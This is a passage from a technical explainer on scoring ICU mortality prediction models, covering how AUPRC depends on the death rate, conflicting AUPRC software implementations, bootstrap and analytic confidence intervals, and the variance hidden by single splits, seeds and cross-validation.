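The chance level of the AUPRC is the death rate, so an obvious repair is to adjust for it. Richardson and colleagues tried three versions: subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect ranking 1. None of them removed the dependence. The bell-curve model shows how badly they can fail:

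| | 13% die | 8% die |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Minus chance level | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Divided by chance level | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Rescaled from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The model ranks patients equally well in both columns. Subtracting the chance level from the AUPRC makes the model look better in the cohort with the higher death rate, while dividing by the chance level makes it look better in the cohort with the lower one. A model with an AUPRC six times the chance level therefore doesn't necessarily rank patients better than a model in another paper with four and a half times.

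The adjustments fail because the death rate affects precision by different amounts along the curve. When nearly all the patients a model flags die, precision is near 1 at either death rate, but when it flags everyone, precision equals the death rate. The total effect therefore depends on the curve's shape, which differs between models and can't be determined from the AUPRC alone. Someone with the full ROC curve can do better by putting a common death rate into the formula above and recalculating the area. This corrects for the death rate but not for differences in how hard the patients are to rank.

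### Four ways to draw one curve

The AUPRC can differ even on a single test set, because the predictions give a limited set of points and there is more than one way to connect them. The usual choice is average precision, the row-by-row sum from the first worked example. The documentation of *average_precision_score*, a function in the popular Python library scikit-learn, warns that joining the points with straight lines can be too optimistic. The function used straight lines before version 0.19, so the same call on the same predictions can give different results in old and new versions. The names can also be confusing, since Lightning AI's *Average Precision*, the manual page of another library, calls average precision equivalent to the AUPRC.

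Joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines is wrong because precision doesn't change linearly with recall between them. Davis and Goadrich (2006) worked out the correct path in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. Suppose one cut-off gives 5 true and 5 false positives, and the next gives 10 true and 30 false. Between the two, each extra true positive brings five false positives on average. At 7 true positives there are 15 false positives, so precision is 7/22, or 0.32, whereas the straight line gives 0.40. In their most extreme example, with 433 positives among more than 56,000 cases, the correct area was 0.031 and the straight line gave 0.50.

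Wide gaps between points come mostly from ties, when many patients have the same predicted risk. Take 20 invented patients, four of whom died. The model gives one of the four a risk of 0.9. It gives nine patients, including the other three deaths, a risk of 0.3, and the remaining ten a risk of 0.05. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 55/64, or 0.86. The AUPRC depends on how the program crosses the gap from the first patient to the tied group:

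| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Average precision (steps) | 0.55 |
| Correct path, as a continuous curve | 0.63 |
| Correct path at whole patients, joined by lines | 0.66 |
| One straight line across the gap | 0.78 |

The difference grows if a program ignores the ties and ranks the nine patients in the order of the input file. Average precision is then 1.00 if the file lists deaths first and 0.50 if it lists them last.

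Straight lines can also give the lower value, as they did in the six-patient example, which had no ties. There, the line to the second death started from the dip in precision caused by patient B, who survived. With hundreds of deaths and no ties, each step is so short that the two methods give almost the same value.

However, ties are common in ICU work. Traditional severity scores add up whole points, so large groups of patients share the same total, and a random forest that counts the votes of its trees can also produce ties. Comparing a traditional severity score with a neural network by drawing straight lines between points on the precision-recall curve is likely to favour the severity score.

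### Ten programs, one set of predictions

In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten programs that they estimate researchers have used in more than 3,000 published studies. They found all four methods in use, along with programming bugs and conceptual errors, such as always starting the curve at a precision of 1. One program ranked tied cases by their order in the input. Most of the ten gave identical AUROCs.

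The team then ran the programs on predictions from four real problems in biology and medicine. In the first, a classifier predicted whether each of 836,148 blood cells was a certain type of immune cell. Because it gave only yes-or-no labels, all cells with the same label were tied, which is close to the worst case. The ten programs produced six different AUPRCs, from 0.416 to 0.684.

The other three problems were contests between several classifiers, and their order changed with the software. In a challenge with 13 teams to predict one cause of premature birth, one team came first in three of the 14 calculations, tenth in four and last in seven. The AUPRCs from two of the programs were negatively correlated across the 13 teams (−0.76). In a contest among 29 methods for finding the targets of genes, one method ranked second with one program and twenty-fifth with another.

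Ties and small test sets make the methods disagree more, so these cases probably overstate the problem for a typical ICU model with finely graded risks. But readers usually can't check, because papers often report an AUPRC without the method used to calculate it. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to name the program, its version and the method, and to report results from more than one method where they can.

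### Which score suits a rare outcome?

Many researchers prefer the AUPRC because it changes with the death rate. The usual reference, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), simulates a classifier that finds 500 of 1,000 true cases while flagging 16% of the negatives. With 1,000 negatives, there are 160 false alarms, and about three in four flagged cases are real. With 10,000, there are 1,600, and only about one in four is real. The ROC curve looks the same both times, so a reader may not notice that the classifier has become much less useful.

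They also compared two simulated classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8. One filled the top of its list with true cases but scattered others far down. The other had few true cases near the bottom but many false positives near the top. The first had the higher AUPRC. A hospital whose response team can visit only a few patients a day would also prefer the first.

AUROC and AUPRC can even rank two models in opposite orders. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one model's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, so the areas can only give opposite rankings when the curves cross. They constructed such a pair with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, in which the first model had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the second had 0.875 and 0.038. In the MIMIC-III benchmark, the channel-wise LSTM with deep supervision has a slightly higher AUPRC than the multitask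 standard LSTM (0.502 to 0.493) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.854 to 0.861), though both gaps are well within the uncertainty.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that rare outcomes are a reason to prefer the AUPRC. They start by writing both scores in the same form. Let t be the predicted risk of a randomly chosen patient who died, and let F(t) be the share of all patients with a higher risk. Then, averaging over the patients who died:

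AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of FPR(t)/F(t)

Apart from the fixed factor (1 − p), the only difference is the division by F(t). F(t) is small near the top of the list, so a false alarm there lowers the AUPRC more than one further down. The following example lists six patients from highest to lowest risk, with D for a patient who died and S for a survivor.

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC (average precision) |
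|---|---|---|
| S D S S D S | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| D S S S D S (top pair corrected) | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| S D S D S S (lower pair corrected) | 0.625 | 0.50 |

Each correction swaps one neighbouring pair and raises the AUROC by the same amount, but the correction at the top raises the AUPRC five times as much. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes matter, however rare the outcome is. They recommend the AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for screening, where missing a case is the more serious error. They recommend the AUPRC when false alarms are expensive, for example when choosing molecules for laboratory tests.

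A second objection to choosing models by AUPRC is that it can be unfair. If one group of patients has a much higher death rate than another, most of the high predicted risks belong to that group, so choosing by AUPRC tends to improve the ranking within it. In a simulation with event rates of 5% and 1%, one way of selecting by AUPRC lowered the AUROC of the low-rate group. This objection is weaker in practice, because the proof requires a perfectly calibrated model for the low-rate group and an event rate there that shrinks towards zero. On four real datasets, including MIMIC, the results were mixed where the groups had similar event rates, and the effect grew with the difference in rates.

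McDermott and colleagues also searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most commonly cited paper was by Davis and Goadrich, who prefer precision-recall curves for such data but, according to McDermott and colleagues, never say that the area under them is the better score.

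Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) go further in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and see no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading. They object that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation and ignores survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. They recommend reporting the AUROC with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness that weighs missed cases against false alarms. Richardson and colleagues, who also criticize the AUPRC, suggest that people who care about the top of the list use a partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve with few false positives. Van Calster and colleagues reject that too, because the tolerable number of false positives depends on how common the outcome is.

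Some recent work still holds the older view. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it, and the guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) teaches that the AUROC can be misleading when positives are rare. Two other papers make better arguments for the AUPRC. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, found that results on an artificially balanced test set could lead to the wrong conclusions about which method is best under realistic conditions. It recommends the AUPRC on a realistic mix of positives and negatives. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), which looks for a rare heart condition in electrocardiograms, chooses models by average precision because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. McDermott and colleagues use much the same reasoning for a different application.

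For a single ICU test set, there is a decent case for either score, and reporting both takes little extra work. The heart study uses average precision to choose its models, but notes that the score is not comparable between datasets in which the condition is more or less common. Comparing AUPRCs between papers therefore can't show which model ranks patients better if one cohort has 13% mortality and the other has 8%, whichever score a reader prefers.

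## What does bootstrapping a test set show, and does it change the score?

Two teams can use the same cohort, task and AUPRC program and still get different scores by chance, because each tests its model on a different, limited sample of patients. To estimate the size of this effect, researchers usually bootstrap the test set. They resample its cases at random thousands of times and score the same predictions on each resampled set. This gives an interval around the score but barely changes the score itself.

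### The procedure

The test-set bootstrap has five steps:

1. Run the finished model once on the n test cases and save each predicted risk next to the outcome.
2. Draw n cases from this list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
3. Calculate the score on the redrawn list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K scores.
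5. Sort the K scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval. With K = 10,000, these are roughly the 250th and the 9,750th scores.

Harutyunyan and colleagues redrew the test set 10,000 times for the mortality task of their MIMIC-III benchmark. They did so only 1,000 times for the two tasks with hourly predictions, whose test sets each contain more than 500,000 cases.

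The table shows four possible redraws of the six invented patients from the first worked example. Patients A and C died, and the original scores were an AUROC of 0.875 and an average precision of 0.83.

| Redrawn cases | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, B, C, D, F | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A, A, C, D, E, F | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, C, E, F | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| B, D, D, E, F, F | undefined | undefined |

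The last redraw contains no deaths, so there are no pairs to rank. This happens in about 9% of redraws of these six patients, but practically never when a test set has hundreds of deaths.

The model plays no part after the first step. Nobody trains it again, so the whole procedure usually takes seconds.

### Why the average stays where it was

The AUROC is the share of all pairs of a death and a survivor that the model ranks correctly. Each death in a redraw is equally likely to be any of the original deaths, and the same is true of survivors. A redrawn pair is therefore a random pick from the original pairs, and the probability that it is ranked correctly is the original AUROC. The average AUROC across all possible redraws that contain both outcomes equals the original exactly. With 10,000 redraws of a typical ICU test set, the average is usually within about 0.0001 of it.

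The mean AUPRC of the redraws matches the original score only approximately, because the AUPRC isn't a simple average over pairs. Each redrawn list has duplicates and fewer distinct patients, which can shift the AUPRC, but the shift is tiny with hundreds of deaths. Harutyunyan and colleagues note in the preprint of the benchmark paper that the mean of the redraws was within 0.01% of the original test score for every metric.

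*All Data Inclusive, Deep Learning Models to Predict Critical Events* (Nallabasannagaari, Reddiboina and colleagues, 2020) gives both kinds of figure for one model, a neural network trained to predict death in the hospital from the first 24 hours of MIMIC-III records, including notes and prescriptions. The test set had 6,424 admissions, of which 9.68%, or about 622, ended in death.

| Score | On the test set | With 10,000 redraws | 95% interval |
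|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.918 | 0.9178 | 0.9062–0.9285 |
| AUPRC | 0.625 | 0.6251 | 0.5828–0.6651 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the four-digit scores are averages over the bootstrap samples or the original scores with an extra digit. This makes no difference to a reader, since the figures agree to three decimal places.

The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from it. The teaching guide *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the redrawn values centre on the sample's own result, so they help in judging uncertainty but don't provide a better estimate. If the test patients happened to be unusually easy to rank, the redrawn patients will be too, so a "bootstrapped AUROC" is no more accurate than the plain one.

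### How wide should the interval be?

A formula can predict the width of an AUROC interval without any redrawing. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, published it for radiologists who wanted to compare imaging methods. For an AUROC of θ, d deaths and s survivors, the standard error (SE) is:

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (d − 1)(Q1 − θ²) + (s − 1)(Q2 − θ²)] / (d × s)

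Q1 is the probability that two randomly chosen patients who died both rank above one random survivor. Q2 is the probability that one patient who died ranks above two random survivors. The formula needs these terms because the pairs share patients. One patient who died despite a low predicted risk is ranked wrongly in hundreds of pairs. If the 1.07 million pairs in the benchmark's test set were independent, only the first term would remain, and the 95% interval would be an implausibly narrow ±0.0007.

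Hanley and McNeil approximate both probabilities from the AUROC alone, with Q1 = θ/(2 − θ) and Q2 = 2θ²/(1 + θ). For a model with an AUROC of 0.86 on the benchmark's 374 deaths and 2,862 survivors, Q1 is 0.754, Q2 is 0.795 and θ² is 0.740. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.1, 5.5 and 159.3, which sum to 164.9. Dividing by 374 × 2,862 gives a variance of 0.000154, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0124. The 95% interval is the AUROC ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.86 ± 0.024.

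Harutyunyan and colleagues report narrower bootstrap intervals, about ±0.018 or ±0.019, for models with an AUROC near 0.86. The formula assumes that the risk scores follow exponential curves. Hanley and McNeil found that this assumption made the interval only slightly too wide. That is right for groups of equal size, because the errors in Q1 and Q2 partly cancel. In an ICU test set with almost eight survivors per death, nearly all the weight falls on Q2, so the errors no longer cancel. Replacing the exponential curves with two bell curves of equal width gives ±0.019, which is consistent with the bootstrap intervals.

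### More redraws or more deaths?

A bootstrap interval is affected by chance both in which patients end up in the test set and in which of them each redraw picks. Increasing the number of redraws, K, reduces only the variation from redrawing. On the benchmark, each end of the AUROC interval varies by about 0.0008 from run to run with 1,000 redraws and by about 0.0003 with 10,000. The interval's width stays near 0.037 however large K is, because every redraw draws from the same test patients, 374 of whom died.

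More deaths narrow the interval. The table gives the expected 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.86, calculated with the Hanley–McNeil formula and with a later variant by Newcombe. On this kind of data, Newcombe's variant gives intervals closer to those from the bootstrap.

| Test set | Deaths | Survivors | Hanley–McNeil | Newcombe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III benchmark | 374 | 2,862 | ±0.024 | ±0.020 |
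| Ten times the survivors | 374 | 28,620 | ±0.024 | ±0.019 |
| Four times the deaths | 1,496 | 2,862 | ±0.013 | ±0.012 |
| A fifth of the PhysioNet 2012 set | 115 | 685 | ±0.044 | ±0.037 |

Quadrupling the number of deaths nearly halves the width of the interval, while adding more than 25,000 survivors barely changes it. If each of the four teams that used the PhysioNet 2012 patients tested on a fifth of them, chance alone could explain the spread in their AUROCs (0.818 to 0.860).

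*powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) presents a free web tool that calculates the smallest test set needed for a confidence interval of a chosen width. The tool applies Newcombe's formula to that width, the expected AUROC and the death rate. The paper's example is SICULA, an ICU mortality model that combines several algorithms and had an AUROC of 0.85 on MIMIC-II. For a test at a new hospital, Grolleau et al. assume a lower AUROC of 0.81 and a death rate of 20%. An interval 0.1 wide then requires 450 patients, 90 of whom die.

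Grolleau and colleagues describe their assumptions as conservative, but this is true only of the assumed AUROC. The assumed death rate is not conservative, because a higher death rate reduces the number of patients needed. At the 11% death rate of MIMIC-II, the same formula gives about 735 patients, although the number of deaths (81) is similar. An interval with a width of 0.1 is also too wide for most comparisons between models. The seven learned models in the benchmark have AUROCs between 0.848 and 0.870, so one such interval could easily contain them all. Narrowing the interval to 0.04 in the SICULA case would take around 2,800 patients and 560 deaths.

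### Percentile, basic, BCa and DeLong intervals

Taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the redrawn scores gives a percentile interval. Two common alternatives use the same redraws differently:

- The basic bootstrap flips the redrawn scores around the original score. If the 97.5th percentile is 0.011 above the original, the lower end of the basic interval is 0.011 below it.
- The BCa bootstrap (bias-corrected and accelerated) estimates how biased and lopsided the redrawn scores are, then uses slightly different percentiles to compensate.

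For the model by Nallabasannagaari and colleagues, the percentile interval for the AUROC is 0.906–0.929, and the flipped interval is 0.907–0.929. For the AUPRC, the two intervals are 0.583–0.665 and 0.585–0.667. With more than 600 deaths, the choice between them hardly matters.

The 1988 DeLong method estimates the variance of the AUROC without resampling. For each patient who died, it calculates the share of survivors the model ranked at lower risk, and for each survivor, the share of patients who died ranked at higher risk. The variance of the AUROC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of deaths, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of survivors. Unlike the Hanley–McNeil shortcut, this method does not assume a particular distribution of risk scores. It can also estimate the covariance between two models' AUROCs on the same patients, which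 makes it useful for paired tests.

In the six-patient example, the shares are 1 for A and 0.75 for C. Among the survivors, the share is 0.5 for B and 1 for each of the others. The standard error is 0.18, so the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from 0.53 to 1.22. The upper end is impossible because an AUROC can't exceed 1.

Six patients are an extreme case, but larger samples can have the same problem. Estimates of a high AUROC have more room to fall than to rise, and a symmetric interval doesn't account for this. For 109 brain scans with an AUROC of 0.905, Hanley and McNeil give a symmetric interval of 0.845 to 0.965 and an asymmetric one, from a binomial chart, of 0.824 to 0.951. Another remedy is to calculate the interval for the logit of the AUROC, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and convert its ends back, which keeps them between 0 and 1.

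*ssROC* (2023) uses a simulation to show how much this helps when evaluating algorithms that identify patients with a given condition from their health records. With 75 labelled records, the plain symmetric 95% interval for the AUROC contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, while the logit version did so 94.9% of the time. With 500 records, the figures were 94.5% and 95.2%.

### How often do the intervals contain the true score?

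Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true score, which is the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar patients. If many teams each drew their own test set and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true score. Coverage is hard to measure on real data because nobody knows the true score.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, avoided this problem by simulating data based on real models. They took the outputs of 19 trained models on each of 12 tasks that involve classifying images, such as X-rays and skin photographs, and did the same for 12 tasks in which models outline organs or tumours. This gave 456 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the truth, so they knew the true score. They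 then drew 10,000 artificial test sets at each of several sizes, mostly from 10 to 250 cases, and calculated each interval from 9,999 redraws. For the AUROC, they went up to 1,000 cases, with fewer simulations at the larger sizes.

The basic bootstrap had the worst coverage in most settings. The percentile bootstrap was the most dependable overall, while BCa did better for the AUROC in small samples. BCa failed badly for the median, which doesn't affect the AUROC but is useful to know because BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library. André and colleagues did not test the DeLong method.

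In the typical combination, percentile intervals for the AUROC needed only about 25 images to reach adequate coverage (92.5%). Those intervals were very wide, however, and with 1,000 images they were still more than 0.05 wide.

These results should carry over fairly well to the AUROC of an ICU model. The study asks the same question about a finished model, and ICU test sets usually have more cases than the simulated ones. There are two differences that matter:

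- **Rare outcomes.** Most coverage failures in classification occurred on imbalanced data. With 50 test images, all the failures for accuracy came from imbalanced datasets, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. A test set with 374 deaths is large enough to avoid this problem, but a subgroup of 60 patients with seven deaths is not.
- **Repeated patients.** All these intervals assume that the test cases are independent. André and colleagues warn that several images of one patient will generally make the interval too narrow. The same applies to several ICU stays of one patient, unless the team redraws whole patients.

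Many of the imaging tasks also had more than two classes, so their AUROC was an average over those classes. The exact sample sizes therefore don't transfer to a model that only predicts death or survival.

### The AUPRC is harder

André and colleagues found an exception to their ranking of methods. When they calculated average precision for each class and then averaged the results, the percentile and BCa intervals were slow to reach good coverage, and the basic bootstrap did better.

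André and colleagues suggest that bias causes the problem. Average precision tends to come out too high in small samples, and higher still in a redrawn set, because it contains fewer distinct cases than the original. The percentile interval includes both errors, whereas flipping the redrawn scores cancels them. They acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because the problem didn't appear when they pooled all the classes into one calculation.

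Boyd, Eng and Page (2013) had already found, in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, that bootstrap intervals for the AUPRC could be unreliable. They simulated risk scores from three pairs of distributions, with 10% of cases positive, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. Coverage of the percentile bootstrap was mostly below 95% and approached that level only as the test sets grew. Intervals from ten-fold cross-validation did worse, with coverage below 75% in some settings.

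The number of deaths matters more here than the size of the test set. At a death rate of 10%, a set of 200 patients has only 20 deaths to redraw. Boyd and colleagues found that the bootstrap intervals were off-centre and sometimes too narrow. They recommend redrawing deaths and survivors separately, so that every redraw has the original death rate. This makes sense because the AUPRC depends on the death rate, but the interval then leaves out uncertainty about the rate itself.

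Their main recommendation is simpler. It treats the AUPRC as if it were a proportion of the d deaths:

AUPRC ± 1.96 × √(AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC) / d)

They also recommend a logit version of the confidence interval, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Both versions had at least 95% coverage in their simulations. The table applies the simple formula to two of the ICU models.

| Model | Deaths | AUPRC | Bootstrap interval | Formula |
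|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask channel-wise LSTM (benchmark) | 374 | 0.533 | 0.480–0.584 | 0.482–0.584 |
| Nallabasannagaari and colleagues | 622 | 0.625 | 0.583–0.665 | 0.587–0.663 |

With hundreds of deaths, the two methods agree almost perfectly, so Boyd and colleagues' warning applies mainly to small test sets. With only 20 deaths and an AUPRC of 0.5, the formula gives an interval of 0.28 to 0.72, and a test set that small would be uninformative whichever method was used.

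A third option is to fit a smooth curve to the predictions. Boyd and colleagues found that assuming bell-shaped risk scores gave the wrong AUPRC when the scores had another shape, even in large samples. *Semi-parametric estimation of the area under the precision-recall curve* (Sahiner, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a method that only needs the scores to follow bell curves after some rescaling that keeps their order. The method's intervals could be at least as accurate as those from the alternatives tested, even when the original scores were not bell-shaped.

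### The model and the split stay fixed

The model's predictions stay the same in every redraw of the test set, so none of these intervals include the variation that comes from training. Retraining the model with another seed, or on a redrawn set of training patients, would change the score.

André and colleagues treat the uncertainty of a trained model and the uncertainty of the procedure that produced it as separate problems, both important. A hospital installing a particular network needs to know the uncertainty of that model, ideally measured on its own patients. A paper claiming that LSTMs predict death better than logistic regression also needs the uncertainty of the procedure, because the claim is about LSTMs in general and not only the one trained for the study.

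Bootstrapping the test set also leaves the split fixed. The benchmark's test stays have a lower death rate than its development stays (11.6% against 13.5%). About 95% of bootstrap samples from the test set will have a death rate between 10.5% and 12.7%, and hardly any will reach 13.5%. A new random choice of test patients would probably have included more deaths, which would tend to raise the AUPRC, but the published intervals reflect very little of this effect.

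Harutyunyan and colleagues also hope that reporting intervals will help against overfitting, which happens when many teams adjust their models to the same public test set. An interval may discourage readers from taking a 0.005 gain in AUROC seriously, but it can't remove the overfitting. Every bootstrap sample is drawn from the same 3,236 stays, so if a team has tuned its model to them, the score and the whole interval are too high.

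## What does a single split hide?

A published AUROC depends on the training patients, the test patients and the random seed. The seed is a number that determines random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. Bootstrapping the test set varies only the test patients. Measuring the effects of the training patients and the seed requires retraining the model with different patients and seeds.

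| What changes | What stays fixed | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | The finished model | Test-set bootstrap |
| Seed | Training and test patients | Repeated seeds |
| Training patients | Test patients | Refit bootstrap, scored on a separate test set |
| Training and tested patients | The dataset as a whole | Repeated splits or cross-validation |

### Seeds and patients

Neural network papers often report the mean and standard deviation (SD) of a score over several seeds. Uddin and colleagues trained their main network with five seeds on one fixed split of MIMIC-IV. On patients from 2017 to 2019, its AUROC was 0.900 ± 0.002. That test set had 6,142 stays and about 780 deaths, for which Newcombe's formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.012. Treating the ±0.002 as the uncertainty about new patients would therefore understate that uncertainty by a factor of about six.

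The SD over seeds is so small because all five networks were trained on the same patients and tested on the same test set. If the test patients happen to be easy to rank, all five scores are too high. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) separates the error that any model trained on a given split would make on its test cases from the error specific to one training run. Averaging over seeds reduces only the run-specific error. For a method without randomness, such as a standard logistic regression, the SD over seeds is zero however small the test set is.

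With a very large test set, the seed can matter more than the choice of test patients. Uddin and colleagues applied the same five networks to 54,696 eICU stays and got an average AUROC of 0.809, with an SD over seeds of 0.009 and a bootstrap interval of 0.804 to 0.813. The interval is for the average of the five networks and, as they note, leaves out variation in training. A hospital that installed only one of the networks could easily get an AUROC of 0.80 or 0.82.

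A test-set bootstrap interval shrinks as the test set grows, even if training is unstable. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The winning model on survey data had an F1 interval of 0.68 to 0.83 on 395 test cases. On national registers, with about a million test cases, the interval was only 0.589 to 0.593, but that precision applies to just the one trained model.

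A stable AUROC can also hide changes in individual patients' predicted risks. *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2019) found that these risks varied considerably between similar networks, and that neither the AUROC nor the AUPRC captured this variation.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared these sources of variation on five tasks involving images, text and protein fragments. The team trained each model 200 times for each source, changing only that source. Redrawing the data caused the most variance, generally more than twice as much as changing the starting weights.

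Each redraw changed the training and test cases together, so this result doesn't separate their effects. But on the three classification tasks, a simple calculation from the number of test cases roughly reproduced the spread, which suggests that most of it came from which cases were in the test set. The team also found that averaging over up to 100 sets of starting weights was, at best, about as accurate as averaging two fully independent repeats of the whole experiment.

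### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation uses every patient for testing. In the five-fold version, the team divides the patients into five groups (folds) and tests on each fold once, using a model trained on the other four folds. It then averages the five scores. With repeated splits, the team draws a new random test set each time, so it can choose any number of splits.

On the MIMIC-III benchmark, five-fold cross-validation would test on all 2,797 deaths instead of 374. With that many deaths, Newcombe's formula gives an interval of about ±0.007, compared with ±0.020 for the fixed test set. The narrower interval is somewhat optimistic because the formula treats five different models as one. The gain matters most when data are scarce. *AI-powered skin spectral imaging enables instant sepsis diagnosis and outcome prediction* (2024), a study of critically ill patients, rejected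 a single test set for this reason.

Five-fold cross-validation scores five models, none of which is the one a hospital would install after retraining on all the patients. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many similar datasets better than it estimates the error of the model trained on the dataset at hand. If two teams had patients with identical measurements but separately drawn outcomes, each could estimate its own model's error just as well from the other team's cross-validation result as from its own. The difference between the average error and a particular model's error shrinks when there are many more patients than predictors, so it matters little for tens of thousands of ICU stays and a few dozen measurements.

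Each model in five-fold cross-validation learns from only 80% of the patients, which should make its score slightly too low. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) tested this in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, using 41,121 hospital visits from MIMIC-III. They held back 20% of the visits, cross-validated on the rest, then retrained the model on all of the rest and scored it on the held-back visits. The cross-validated scores were too low by up to about 2% for the AUROC and 9% for the AUPRC, and the gap was largest with few folds.

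Luck could explain much of this, though. When Wilimitis and Walsh repeated the test with ten different held-out sets, the cross-validated AUPRC ranged from 8% too high to 10% too low. Each set had about 860 deaths, and with that many, the simple formula from Boyd and colleagues gives an interval of ±9% around an AUPRC of 0.37. A team that drew only one of these sets could not have known whether it was a lucky one.

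### Why the spread over folds is a poor standard error

Scores from different folds are not independent, so the common shortcut of dividing their SD by the square root of the number of folds does not give a valid standard error. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three of their four parts, and every patient tested in one fold helped to train the other four models. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate the variance of the cross-validation result without bias for every kind of data. They warn that methods that ignore the correlations between folds can grossly underestimate the variance.

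Suppose J splits give scores with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The variance of their average is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

More splits shrink the second term but not the first. The correlation also makes the scores look more consistent than they are. An error shared by all of them doesn't show up as a difference between them, so the observed variance between splits averages only σ²(1 − ρ).

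Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, suggest a rough correction. They approximate ρ by the share of the data in each test set, which leads to:

standard error = SD × √(1/J + test size/training size)

The table applies it to random splits with 80% of the patients for training, 20% for testing and an SD of 0.010 between scores.

| Number of splits | SD/√J | Corrected standard error |
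|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0045 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.0032 | 0.0059 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0051 |

With the shortcut, a team could make its uncertainty as small as it liked by running more splits, without collecting data from new patients. The corrected figure never falls below 0.005. In simulations with 500 small datasets, Nadeau and Bengio found that a test based on the shortcut had a "ridiculously high" rate of false alarms, while the corrected test was about right or slightly cautious.

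Intervals based on the errors for individual cases have a similar problem. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 predictors each, and intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. This is an extreme setting, and an ordinary ICU cohort should be less affected. To get better intervals, Bates and colleagues repeat cross-validation inside parts of the data. They call this nested cross-validation, although that name usually refers to a method for choosing a model's settings.

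The approximation by Nadeau and Bengio also implies that averaging over 80/20 splits, however many are used, can never give a more precise score than a single test set five times as large. Eve and colleagues found this limit about right for stable methods but too low for others. In their simulations, averaging over 200 splits was as precise as using a test set about five times as large for ridge regression, a penalized linear model, and ten times as large for a small neural network. On real tumour images and user reviews, 20 splits matched a test set up to about 11 times as large. Networks trained on different patients make more varied mistakes, so averaging cancels more of them. These figures cover only the noise from testing on a limited number of cases, and neither real dataset involved a rare outcome such as death in the ICU.

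### What "± 0.01" can mean

Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 0.86 ± 0.01. The table shows what this would imply about performance on new patients under five common definitions of "±". The rows for folds use the Nadeau–Bengio correction and a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, because an SD estimated from only five scores is uncertain.

| What the team calculated | What it describes | Rough 95% interval |
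|---|---|---|
| Half-width of a 95% test-set bootstrap interval | One finished model | ±0.01 |
| Standard error from a test-set bootstrap | One finished model | ±0.02 |
| SD over five folds | The method, averaged over training sets | ±0.02 |
| SD over five folds, divided by √5 | The method, averaged over training sets | ±0.04 |
| SD over five seeds | Retraining on the same patients | Unknown |

A reported "± 0.01" can therefore mean a 95% interval of ±0.01 or one four times as wide. Readers can't convert an SD over seeds into a 95% interval without knowing how many deaths the test set had.

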